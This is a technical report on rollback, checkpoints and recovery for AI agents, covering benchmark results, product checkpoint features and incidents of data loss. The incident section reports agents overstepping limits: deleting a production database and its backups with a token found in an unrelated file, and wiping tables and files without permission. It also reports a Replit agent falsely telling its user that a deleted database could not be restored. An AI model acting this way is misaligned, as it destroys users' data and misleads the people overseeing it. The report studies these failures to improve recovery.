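| Text box that saves only the first edit | First edit | Full text | First edit |
| Rich-text editor, no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Closing a tab can therefore be harmless or destroy the draft, depending on how the web page stores text, which browser is running and how the person tries to recover the text. No single label for a "close tab" tool can be right in every case. The registry lists the tool as hard to recover, and Sufi rated a similar tool for closing the browser as irreversible.

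Waghmare and Sufi controlled Safari through its ordinary window and the other two browsers through automation software, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone. A browser keeps its stored data in a profile. When they restarted Chromium and Firefox with a separate profile, even the text that the page had saved on the computer did not come back. An operator who gives each task a clean profile is therefore likely to lose unfinished drafts between tasks.

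### Delay, recall and escrow

Some actions are irreversible only because of how a service handles them, and a different arrangement can make them reversible for a while.

A mail service can delay each message so that the sender has time to cancel it, but this also delays the correct messages. If an agent sends 200 correct emails for every wrong one, a one-minute delay adds a total of 200 minutes of waiting across recipients for each mistake it could stop. It stops the mistake only if somebody notices within that minute. A longer delay lets people catch more errors but makes the agent less useful for anything urgent.

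With a recall window, the service delivers the message at once and lets the sender withdraw it for a limited time, but a recipient may read it first. Recall also requires the recipient's mail system to cooperate, and recipients have to accept that messages may vanish from their mailboxes. Waghmare and Sufi's tool records include an optional field for undo windows, which a runtime could use to warn the operator before a window closes.

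For payments, the buyer and seller can use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both have met the agreed terms. If the agent has ordered the wrong goods, the buyer may be able to cancel and get the money back before the seller ships them. However, the seller waits longer to be paid, the buyer can't use the money in the meantime, and somebody has to pay the third party. Escrow doesn't work for disclosures, because a recipient has the information as soon as they can read the document. Withholding access until later only delays the message.

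Strom and Yemini's patent describes a more general arrangement, in which the receiver agrees to treat an output as provisional. Their example is a database that can start work on a request and then wait for a final signal to commit or abort. The sender can release the request early, and the database discards the work if the sender later aborts. Strom and Yemini accept this waste because most requests go through and finish sooner.

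A hotel could offer an agent the same terms by holding a room for an hour without a booking. The agent would learn the price, and the room would stay available while the agent looked for a car. But the hotel might turn away other guests during that hour, so it would have reason to charge for the hold or limit how many rooms an agent could hold at once.

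## Does rollback help agents finish their tasks?

Rollback can reduce the damage an agent does, and it can help the agent finish its task by giving it a good state from which to try again. Suppose an agent has to update 500 prices in a shop's database and corrupts the table halfway through. Restoring the table removes the damage but also brings back the old prices, so the agent completes the task only if it tries again and succeeds.

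The number of completed tasks shows whether rollback helps agents finish their work, but not how well it prevents unwanted effects. Under injected faults, Atomix finished about as many tasks as checkpoint replay did, even though it was much better at holding back invalid emails. STRATUS gives clearer evidence that rollback helps agents finish tasks, since it solved far more problems when it undid failed repairs before retrying.

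### Separating recovery from competence

If an agent fails a task after a fault, it may have recovered badly, or it may have been unable to do the task in the first place. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, separate the two by running each task twice with the same model and settings, once normally and once with a fault. An agent counts as competent at the task if the normal run succeeds. The conditional recovery success rate covers only those tasks:

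CRSR = P(success | fault, competent)

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks, and neither completes a task with a fault that it failed without one:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with no fault | 50 | 80 |
| Completed with a fault | 40 | 40 |
| Plain success rate under faults | 40% | 40% |
| CRSR | 40/50 = 80% | 40/80 = 50% |

Agent A recovers well and agent B recovers badly, but their plain rates are the same because A can do only half the tasks, while B can do most of them. Comparing the agents by CRSR can also mislead, because A's 50 tasks may be easier to recover than B's 80. When Sah and colleagues compared two models, they used only the ten tasks that both could do.

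UndoBench has 36 fault scenarios and 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and cloud services. The main experiment used 12 workflows and one kind of fault, in which a change takes effect but the agent receives an error instead of a confirmation. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, completed 84% of the normal runs and 39% of the runs with a fault. Their CRSR was 47%.

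Repeating the failed call gave a CRSR of 43% and duplicated an effect in 53% of runs. Adding idempotency keys raised the CRSR to 53%, but only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised the keys. With two newer hosted models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, the CRSR with keys was 33%. It rose to 97%, with no duplicates, when Sah and colleagues added key support to all 12 workflows. Much of the poor recovery was therefore due to service interfaces that didn't support keys.

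The timing of the fault also made a large difference. The table shows the CRSR of the two hosted models on four workflows:

| Response to the error | Fault before any change | Fault partway through | Fault after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first, then decide | 77% | 26% | 75% |

In the cloud workflow, the agent had to start a new version of a service and then direct traffic to it, and the fault occurred between the two steps. When the agent checked first, it found that the new version was already running, so it only had to redirect the traffic. In the Git workflow, checking didn't help because the interrupted command had left a lock file that blocked further Git commands.

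Despite its name, UndoBench doesn't test rollback. Sah and colleagues left out checkpoints because nobody can take a snapshot of a remote payment service, and sagas because their agents had no compensations prepared. The middle column still suggests where rollback could help most. For example, a checkpoint of the project folder taken before the interrupted command would not contain the lock file.

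### Going back with a note about the failure

AgentRewind (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent itself decide to go back to an earlier point in its work. It saves the conversation and the workspace files at every call to the model, and gives the agent two extra tools. One lists the earlier checkpoints with a summary of what happened after each. The other restores a checkpoint the agent chooses and requires the agent to write a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.

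AgentRewind then restores the conversation and the workspace files, but nothing else, to the same checkpoint. It adds the note to the restored conversation, along with the notes from any earlier rewinds. It takes the results of the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again.

To test it, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has between 5 and 12 requirements, which a program checks in a fixed order. The agent never sees the full checklist. When it submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it has not met and can then continue. A run fails after five submissions in a row that stop at the same requirement.

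They compared AgentRewind with three other strategies. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| After a rejected submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a small model that blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
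| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows how the strategies differ. The agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and then build a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately damaged and had to stay that way. When GPT-5.4 mini continued from its current state, it repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It later made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the run met nine of the ten requirements.

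Restarting brought back the original files but discarded the finished repairs, and 26 attempts still didn't complete the task. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the setting, went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, and kept the repaired library. It then used the correct setting and met all ten requirements.

MettleBench suits rollback because its requirements share one workspace and many of its tasks involve operations that destroy data. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Zhuang and colleagues did not write. GPT-5.4 completed 83.1% of the 89 tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% by continuing, a difference of about four tasks. It completed 70.8% by restarting.

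Zhuang and colleagues set no limits on time, steps or tokens, and don't report how much time or how many tokens the rewinds used. Their results therefore don't show whether AgentRewind would still be ahead under such limits.

### Why a restored agent repeats its mistake

Restoring the conversation to an earlier point removes the evidence of the failure, so the model is likely to make the same choice again. Suppose it picks the wrong setting 90% of the time. If it has no record of earlier attempts, its chance of failing three times in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If a note about the first failure cuts the error rate to 30%, that chance falls to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8%.

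Zhuang and colleagues tested the importance of the note by removing one part of AgentRewind at a time. All versions used GPT-5.4 on MettleBench:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Conversation not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failure | 51.2% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |

Without any rollback, the agent completed 62.2% of tasks, so two of the three incomplete versions of rollback did worse than none. An agent without the note loses both its recent work and what it learned from that work. If the conversation is restored but the files are not, the two no longer match.

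These runs used temperature zero, which makes a repeated choice especially likely, so the note might matter less at a higher temperature.

The note can also mislead the agent. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* that some of what an agent learns becomes false when the runtime restores an earlier state. After a restore, "I have converted the database" is no longer true, but "the converter rejects dates before 1970" still is. Their system, RIR, keeps the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out the current state, which the agent has to get from the restored conversation.

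RIR must also record the conditions under which something failed. If the note records only that a command doesn't work, the agent may avoid that command even after fixing the setting that caused the failure.

Yu and colleagues measured the effects of notes and rollback separately on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments. With DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary agent completed 67.9% of the tasks. Notes alone raised this to 70.5%, rollback alone to 69.4%, and the full system to 76.8%. With the stronger Qwen3.8-27B, the figures were 70.1%, 75.6%, 74.2% and 79.7%, in the same order. Most of the benefit came from using notes and rollback together, at least with DeepSeek-V3.

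### How far back to go

Rolling back too far discards good work, but the cause of the failure remains if the agent doesn't roll back far enough. Yu and colleagues therefore look for the latest checkpoint that removes the problem when restored. Suppose an agent deletes a database column at step 12 and notices at step 30 that it needs the data. A checkpoint from step 25 lacks the column. Checkpoints from just before steps 5 and 12 both contain it, but restoring the later one keeps seven more steps of work.

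RIR uses a language model to find the part of the run that caused the failure and then choose a checkpoint within it. With Qwen3.8-27B, this completed 79.7% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 72.0% when the model chose a checkpoint in one step and 71.6% when RIR always went back to the start. The completion rate was 75.6% without rollback, so rolling back to a poorly chosen checkpoint was worse than not rolling back.

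Restoring the latest good checkpoint may still be wrong for the task if later work depends on what the restore removes. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. The first is to read three people's calendars and propose meeting times, and the second is to pick a time and send invitations. If the calendar data is stale, a runtime can restore and repeat the first subtask, but the assistant has already sent invitations, possibly for a time that the corrected calendars rule out.

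DART is a runtime that checks for this before it restores anything. Developers first describe each subtask: what it reads and produces, when it has reached a stable point, and which of its effects rollback may cross. When a subtask fails, DART searches that subtask's checkpoints from newest to oldest and restores the first one that meets these conditions:

- The failure belongs to one identifiable subtask, and the restore affects only that subtask.
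- No later subtask has committed work based on the output that the restore would remove.
- The restore doesn't cross an effect that the developers have ruled out.

If no checkpoint qualifies, DART runs the whole task again. Yang and colleagues say this is always safe, but in their example, rerunning the task would send a second set of invitations unless the runtime prevented duplicates.

DART was tested on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. The hardest failures came after a subtask had already committed part of its work, such as a display error after the agent had submitted a schedule. Rolling back to the start of the subtask failed in all these cases. DART resumed from the last stable point and completed every task, repeating a median of one or two actions. Rerunning the whole task also succeeded every time, but repeated between 16.5 and 29 actions. For scheduling, DART cut the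 median recovery time from 34.7 seconds to 1.1 seconds.

DART and a complete rerun both finished every task, so DART's advantage is speed. For simpler failures, DART did about as well as returning to the start of the subtask. Yang and colleagues found no unsafe restores among the 35 that DART allowed, but they judged safety by their own rules.

### Knowing when to roll back

DART starts from a visible failure, such as an error message or a timeout. An error message is easy to detect but can be misleading, as it was throughout UndoBench's main experiment.

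A validator, which is a program that checks the result, can find mistakes that produce no error. MettleBench gives every agent a reliable validator that reports the first unmet requirement. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on such outside checks to detect that it is stuck. Programmers often have automated tests that can serve as validators, but somebody who asks an agent to write a market report usually has no such check.

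Without a validator, a language model has to judge whether the work is going well. GA-Rollback, described in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent* (2025), gives this job to a second model, which reviews the agent's steps for the most recent error, working from last to first on long tasks. If it finds one, GA-Rollback restores the environment to the point before the error and gives the agent an explanation of the error. GA-Rollback also limits how many steps a single rollback can undo.

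Yu and colleagues tested GA-Rollback on ScienceWorld, household tasks in ALFWorld and general research questions in GAIA. Its average success rate was slightly higher than an ordinary agent's with Qwen3-14B (41.0% against 39.2%), but lower with Qwen3.8-27B (70.0% against 71.9%) and much lower with DeepSeek-V3 (47.7% against 62.9%).

Unnecessary rollbacks are one possible reason, since GA-Rollback restored a state about three times per ScienceWorld task and RIR only about once. But they can't be the whole explanation, because with DeepSeek-V3 on ALFWorld, GA-Rollback averaged 0.22 rollbacks per task, so at most 22% of tasks had one, yet the success rate fell by 23 percentage points. The test also comes from the developers of a competing system.

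WebRollback (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is narrower still. It applies rollback to browser navigation, letting an agent return to an earlier web page and try another link.

RIR combines the agent's own judgement with regular checks. The agent can ask to go back, but a separate reviewer, which uses the same language model, decides whether to allow it. The reviewer also examines the run on a schedule. If it lets the agent continue, it gives the situation an urgency ρ between 0 and 1, which sets the number of steps until the next review:

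L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

With the default range of 4 to 8 steps, an urgency of 1 brings the next review after four steps and an urgency of 0.25 after seven. The share of ScienceWorld tasks completed depended on when reviews took place:

| When reviews happen | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the agent asks | 34.3% | 73.4% | 73.4% |
| Only at fixed intervals | 33.6% | 74.5% | 73.8% |
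| On request and at fixed intervals | 36.9% | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| On request and at intervals set by urgency | 36.7% | 76.8% | 79.7% |

More reviews didn't always help. With DeepSeek-V3, the third arrangement led to the most reviews and rollbacks but the lowest success rate. Some of the differences are small, however, since three percentage points is about eight of the 271 tasks.

A false alarm can make the agent abandon an approach that was about to work. RIR therefore instructs its reviewer to check first for a missing precondition. For example, if an agent can't open a cupboard because it is in the wrong room, it should walk to the right room instead of going back ten steps. The reviewer also doesn't roll back when the problem is a mistaken belief that the agent's notes already contradict, because restoring the files wouldn't correct the belief.

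A mistake detected late has had time to spread. Zhuang and colleagues took 50 runs in which GPT-5.4 had kept going until it failed five times at the same requirement, and made two copies of each. Continuing one copy rescued 8% of the runs, and using AgentRewind on the other rescued 30%. When AgentRewind was available from the start, it cut the overall failure rate from 37.8% to 12.2%, a reduction of about two-thirds. This suggests that rollback works better before an agent is badly stuck, although the comparison is rough because the 50 runs may have included unusually hard tasks.

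### Will stronger models still need it?

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and can repair more of them without going back. If this made rollback unnecessary, its benefit should shrink as models improve. The table compares each system with an agent that simply continues. The last column gives the share of the remaining failures that the system removed:

| System and test | Model | Success without it | Success with it | Failures removed |
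|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind, MettleBench | GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 51.2% | 26% |
| AgentRewind, MettleBench | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 87.8% | 68% |
| RIR, average of three benchmarks | Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 47.0% | 13% |
| RIR, average of three benchmarks | DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 69.4% | 18% |
| RIR, average of three benchmarks | Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 76.5% | 16% |

The share of failures that rollback removed didn't fall steadily as the models got better, and in AgentRewind's tests it rose. A better model may be better at noticing a mistake, choosing a checkpoint and writing a useful note. DART depends less on the model, because its developers' rules determine which checkpoint to restore. It completed the hardest scheduling case with models from all five families that Yang and colleagues tried.

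None of these experiments used models as strong as the frontier models that Li tested for duplicate actions. Easy benchmarks also leave less room for improvement than harder and longer tasks do. Qwen3.8-27B completed 96% of the ALFWorld tasks without rollback. On MettleBench, AgentRewind's lead over the best alternative was modest for tasks with short runs and much larger for the others.

Better judgement also can't recover lost data. A stronger model might have noticed the wrong setting in the catalogue program, but after the program overwrote the six files, the agent needed a saved copy to restore their exact contents.

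## What do products restore, and what have real losses shown?

Most people who use agents don't build their own runtime, so if an agent overwrites their files, they can restore only copies that a product or hosting company has already made.

### What each product saves

Anthropic's *Checkpointing* describes what Claude Code saves, and Cursor documents its own coding agent. Google's *Checkpointing* covers Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, and Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* covers the Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents. LangChain's *Use time-travel* explains how to return to an earlier point in LangGraph. Agent Rewind, from the security company Rubrik, backs up the business systems that a customer's agents work on. In the table, a dash means the cited documentation gives no period.

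| Product | What it saves | When | For how long | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that its editing tools change, and the conversation | Before each prompt that starts a turn | The session's 100 most recent checkpoints, by default until about 30 days after the last one | Files that only shell commands changed, most subagents' edits to other files, and usually edits by people or other sessions |
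| Cursor | The agent's changes to the code | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Until an automatic clean-up | Manual edits, and work by cloud or background agents |
| Gemini CLI | All project files, the conversation and the pending tool call | When the user approves a file-editing tool, if the feature is on | – | Everything outside the project |
| LangGraph | The workflow's state | After each round of scheduled operations | – | Outside services, and data stored outside the workflow's state |
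| ADK | One session's state and files | The user can return to the point before any earlier request | – | State shared between sessions, and outside systems |
| Agent Rewind | Files, databases, configurations and code | Before the agent acts | – | Bank transfers and other actions outside the customer's systems |

Claude Code's checkpoint limits matter most when somebody finds a mistake late. A user who sends 20 prompts an hour in one session reaches the limit of 100 checkpoints after five hours, and each new checkpoint then replaces the oldest. After the 30-day clean-up removes the saved files, a rewind can fail with the message "No files were restored".

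Gemini CLI's checkpoints are off by default. Cursor creates them automatically, but only for agents working on the user's own computer. Cloud and background agents have no restore button because their changes happen in a remote environment, according to a reply in the Cursor support forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*.

### Changes made by shell commands

Claude Code starts tracking a file when one of its editing tools first changes it. Suppose it edits a price list with one of these tools, then runs a shell command that reformats the price list and deletes a sales table. Rewinding undoes both changes to the price list but doesn't bring back the sales table, because no editing tool had changed it. Anthropic recommends Git for files like the sales table, but Git can restore them only if somebody has committed them.

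Rewinding can also miss changes made by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. It usually restores only files that the main agent had already edited. A Cursor user reported the same behaviour in *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, although that report concerns one pre-release version.

Gemini CLI copies the whole project instead, so restoring a checkpoint also reverses what later shell commands did to project files. But Google's documentation lists only file-editing tools as triggers for a checkpoint, and Tabnine, whose coding agent has a similar design, warns that shell commands don't trigger one. If the agent's first action is a shell command that deletes half the project, there may be no checkpoint to restore. Restoring the whole project also erases any work people have done in it since the checkpoint.

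Cline saves the project files after every tool call, including shell commands. Cursor defines a checkpoint as a snapshot of the agent's changes to the codebase, which doesn't make clear whether changes made by shell commands are included. A user can test this by having the agent delete a disposable file with a shell command and then trying to restore it.

### Changes in outside services

LangGraph and ADK mainly restore the agent's own records. Returning to an earlier LangGraph checkpoint can repeat requests to outside services, such as payments. LangChain also warns that the command for editing a past checkpoint starts a new branch and leaves the original history in place, rather than rolling anything back. LangChain says long-term memory, such as a user's preferences, is kept in a store separate from the checkpoint.

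Google's ADK restores the state and files of one session, but not anything that belongs to the user or the whole application. Google makes the developer responsible for restoring outside systems. ADK also updates the state, files and event log separately instead of in one atomic transaction, so a failure partway through could leave them inconsistent. Google advises against rewinding a session that is still active.

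Agent Rewind covers more because it takes snapshots of the customer's databases and other business systems. Rubrik claims the product can reverse one agent's changes without disturbing other people's. According to NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind*, agents must expose their actions to monitoring. An agent that finds a password and contacts a service directly might leave no record of what to reverse. Rubrik manager Devvret Rishi acknowledged in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that bank transfers and actions beyond a company's own systems are harder to undo.

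### A database that Replit could restore after all

Reports of real losses show how recovery succeeds or fails, but they don't give a failure rate. They don't include the number of tasks that agents finished safely, and people are more likely to publicise a lost database than a mistake they reversed in a minute. Some also rest on a single social media post.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs, wrote that an agent from Replit had deleted a database without permission. Replit's product builds software from ordinary-language requests. The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible. According to IT Brew, Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis said that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had hallucinated its answer. Replit then changed the agent to search the company's documentation for accurate information.

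Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says checkpoints now include connected databases as well as files and the conversation. A product that saved only code could not have restored Lemkin's data.

### What happened at PocketOS?

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described how it lost its live database on Friday, 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6:

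1. The agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when its login details did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete volumes.
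4. It sent one deletion request, and Railway's interface for programs carried it out without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the live data and its backups, and by Crane's account both disappeared within nine seconds. The newest backup he could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars and the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

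News reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, also described the data from the months after the old backup as permanently lost. Both accounts match what Crane wrote on the weekend of the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible.

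But Crane later said that the chief executive of Railway, the hosting company, had told him the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his post of 27 April. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said the customer was running again with "all their data". Crane and Railway therefore agree that the deleted data was restored within about three days. The claim that the recovery was complete comes from Railway, which has an interest in making it.

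Even a complete recovery could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental businesses. PocketOS had also restarted from the three-month-old backup, so it presumably had to combine the recovered records with whatever its customers had entered over the weekend.

### Three later reports

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) retells a Reddit post from July 2026. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure, to compare two versions of a structure. Prisma does this by emptying and rebuilding a scratch copy called a shadow database. The agent specified the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma wiped all 22 tables. The developer recovered most of the information, but not all, from backups and other sources.

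The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests that it only makes a comparison. A runtime that classified commands by name could easily have allowed it as a read-only command.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that such losses are failures of tools rather than of agents. Prisma says version 8 of its software has no shadow database or reset command. This removes one cause, but an agent with full access to a live database can still delete its tables in other ways.

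In September 2026 another Reddit user described an agent deleting 48,218 working files in under two minutes. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent was clearing out a test copy of the project. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location. The agent followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It also destroyed the stored contents of the project's Git repository, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not rebuild the files. The user has since deleted the post.

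The third report may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited anonymous sources who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server, and that the agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed the loss and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. But The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's investigation blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. TV4's programme director said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors can edit the season again.

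The television case is therefore weak evidence about agents, but it is still relevant to backups, which have to work whoever deletes the files.

### Keep a copy that the agent can't delete

At PocketOS, one token could delete both the data and its backups. In the September case, the Git history was on the same computer as the files, where the same clean-up could reach it. Cursor and Gemini CLI also store their checkpoints on the user's computer, so an agent with a shell and the user's permissions could delete them too.

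Narrower permissions reduce the risk. Crane complained that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the loss.

Permissions can be wrong, though, so the operator also needs a backup under a separate account whose password the agent can't reach. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters such as a data centre failure. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the PocketOS data was restored from one of them, but some recoverable copy must have survived the agent's request.

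A backup at a different company also protects against the hosting company's own mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund whose cloud systems Google deleted by accident. Google had replicated the data across regions, but this did not stop the deletion. The fund kept its data because it had a backup with another provider.

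Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends not letting the agent choose individual commands for critical changes. He told IT Brew that a fixed script should make these changes with specified credentials and write an "undo file" that holds the original state or the exact steps to restore it. The operator should store that file where the agent can't change it.

### Delay deletion on every route

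Before the PocketOS loss, Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when a customer made them through its website. Deletions through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately. Railway afterward extended the delay to the API and to backups.

Delaying a deletion helps only if somebody notices it before the delay ends. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once, but a company that closes for the weekend might have noticed too late.

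Delayed deletion also doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites. In the July case, Prisma emptied the tables but left the database in place, so a delay on deleting storage volumes would not have helped. CJ Combs, a consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, dealt with a similar risk for a cleaning company whose agent might replace good records with bad ones. He added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary area and looks for signs of overwriting, so an employee can undo a mistake.

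### Try the restore beforehand

Mastiff lost its edit even though it had a backup system. Backup software can report success after copying something, even if nobody can use the copy. An operator can test the latest backup by restoring it to a separate system, opening the application and looking for the newest records.

This test also shows how old the newest usable backup is, and therefore how much work a loss would destroy. Crane learned the age of his backup only after he needed it. If a rental company takes 200 bookings a day and its newest usable backup is 90 days old, it could lose about 18,000 bookings. A nightly backup would limit the loss to about 200.

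People also need to know the restoration procedure. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway customer tried to reach deleted data by attaching the volume to a service again. Railway's support bot explained that the volume stays frozen during the 48 hours and that administrators must use a restoration link sent by email. The customer would have learned this from a practice run, before any data was at risk.

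### Let a person decide whether the data is gone

The Replit agent's false claim that the database was unrecoverable could have done more damage than the deletion. An owner who believes such a claim may rebuild the database from scratch, let the backup expire or overwrite a usable copy.

Having the agent read the documentation reduces this risk, but documentation can be too pessimistic. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quoted the documentation to tell another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. That customer had lost the volume on 13 April. Eleven days later, the same kind of request deleted PocketOS's data, and Railway recovered it despite what its documentation said. The two cases may have differed in ways that Railway has not described.

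The person responsible should therefore stop the agent, ask the hosting company to look for surviving copies, and test any restore on a separate system. Stopping the agent comes first because, as Abdelwahab observes, an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and may make things worse. Replit's procedure also leaves the decision to a person, who must choose the checkpoint, confirm the rollback and check the project afterwards.

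An agent can still choose its own checkpoints for routine work in a project folder, as AgentRewind's agents did. In AgentRewind, the runtime kept the saved copies and a separate program checked the results, so nobody had to rely on the agent's own account of what could be recovered.

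## What does rollback add to a plain log?

After PocketOS lost its database, people had to rebuild the rental businesses' bookings by hand from other records. A plain log of an agent's actions leaves an operator with similar manual work, because it records what the agent did but can't reverse it.

If the runtime in the travel example kept only a log, the task would end with $700 spent on a trip without a car. Somebody would have to notice the failed car booking, find the other two booking references, cancel both bookings and write to the client.

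### Four kinds of record

Engineers use the word "log" for several kinds of record. An activity trace lists the agent's calls and the replies, mainly to help developers find faults. An audit log shows an investigator who did what and on whose authority, and it is tamper-evident if a reader can tell that somebody has changed it. An event log lists every change to a set of data in enough detail for software to rebuild the data from the beginning. A recovery log, such as a database's write-ahead log, holds the old value or inverse action that the runtime needs to reverse each change.

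For the hotel booking, the four entries might look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity trace | 14:02, book_hotel, two nights from 3 June; reply: "confirmed, H-220, $300" |
| Audit log | Entry 2: agent 12 called book_hotel for client 88 under approval A-5; previous hash 9f3c, this hash 41b7 |
| Event log | Event 2: trip 88 gains hotel booking H-220; budget falls by $300 |
| Recovery log | Step 2, completed; to reverse, call cancel_hotel with H-220; expected refund $260 |

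The hashes make the audit log tamper-evident. Software calculates each one from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = hash(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If someone changes the approval number in entry 2, the entry no longer matches h₂. Correcting h₂ would create a mismatch at entry 3, and so on to the end of the log. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, and deleting the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. The operator can detect both by regularly sending the latest hash to a separate system. The hashes can't show whether an entry was true when the runtime wrote it.

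Software can replay an event log to work out what the data looked like at any point. If the client's budget is $1,000, replaying the flight booking leaves $600 and replaying the hotel booking leaves $300. The replay must recalculate the figures without calling the booking tool again, which would buy a second room. It rebuilds only the operator's data and has no effect on the hotel's.

The entries above answer different questions:

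| Question | Activity trace | Audit log | Event log | Recovery log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the hotel reply? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Who approved the booking? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Has anybody altered the entry? | No | Yes | No | No |
| How much money was left beforehand? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Which call cancels the booking? | No | No | No | Yes |

A developer can add fields, so one log can do several of these jobs. But a recovery log can leave out actions that matter to an investigator, such as reading a file of passwords or attempting a call that the runtime refuses. Neither action changes anything, so the runtime has nothing to reverse.

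An audit log may also not be enough for recovery, because even a full record of the earlier state meets only the first of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for exact restoration. In their scheme, if the runtime allows an edit because it has saved a copy of the file, the audit record must include a reference to that copy.

### Logging and rollback compared

| | Plain log | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
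| Prevention | None, unless a monitor reads the log and stops the agent | Staging can stop an effect before release; restoring and compensating happen afterwards |
| Detection | Gives people and monitors evidence to search | Begins only after something has detected a mistake |
| Attribution | Shows which agent acted and, in an audit log, on whose authority | Depends on a log |
| Restoration | People do it | The runtime does it if it has a copy or an inverse |
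| Run-time cost | A small write for each call | Copies, checks and delayed effects |
| Integration work | One connection, where the runtime passes calls to tools | An adapter or inverse for each tool that changes something |
| Trust required | Every call reaches the log, and nobody can alter it | The same, plus correct adapters and the authority to reverse changes |

A log takes less work to build than rollback, mainly because the runtime can record a call without knowing what the tool does. For 200 tools, Atomix's adapters would come to about 3,400 lines of code at 17 lines each, and somebody would have to check every one. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how often tasks fail. Suppose an agent arranges 200 trips a week, 3% of them fail partway, and a person needs 20 minutes to sort out each failure. That is two hours of work a week, so if a developer needs 40 hours to write and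 test the compensations, it would take 20 weeks to save that much time. With ten trips a week, it would take 400 weeks. These figures leave out missed cancellation deadlines, which can make even rare failures expensive.

Rollback also requires more authority than logging, which only needs permission to add entries. A runtime that compensates must be able to cancel bookings, issue refunds and overwrite files. An attacker who gained control of the runtime could do the same, and *Always-On Agents* lists rollback as a "fresh attack surface" for this kind of system.

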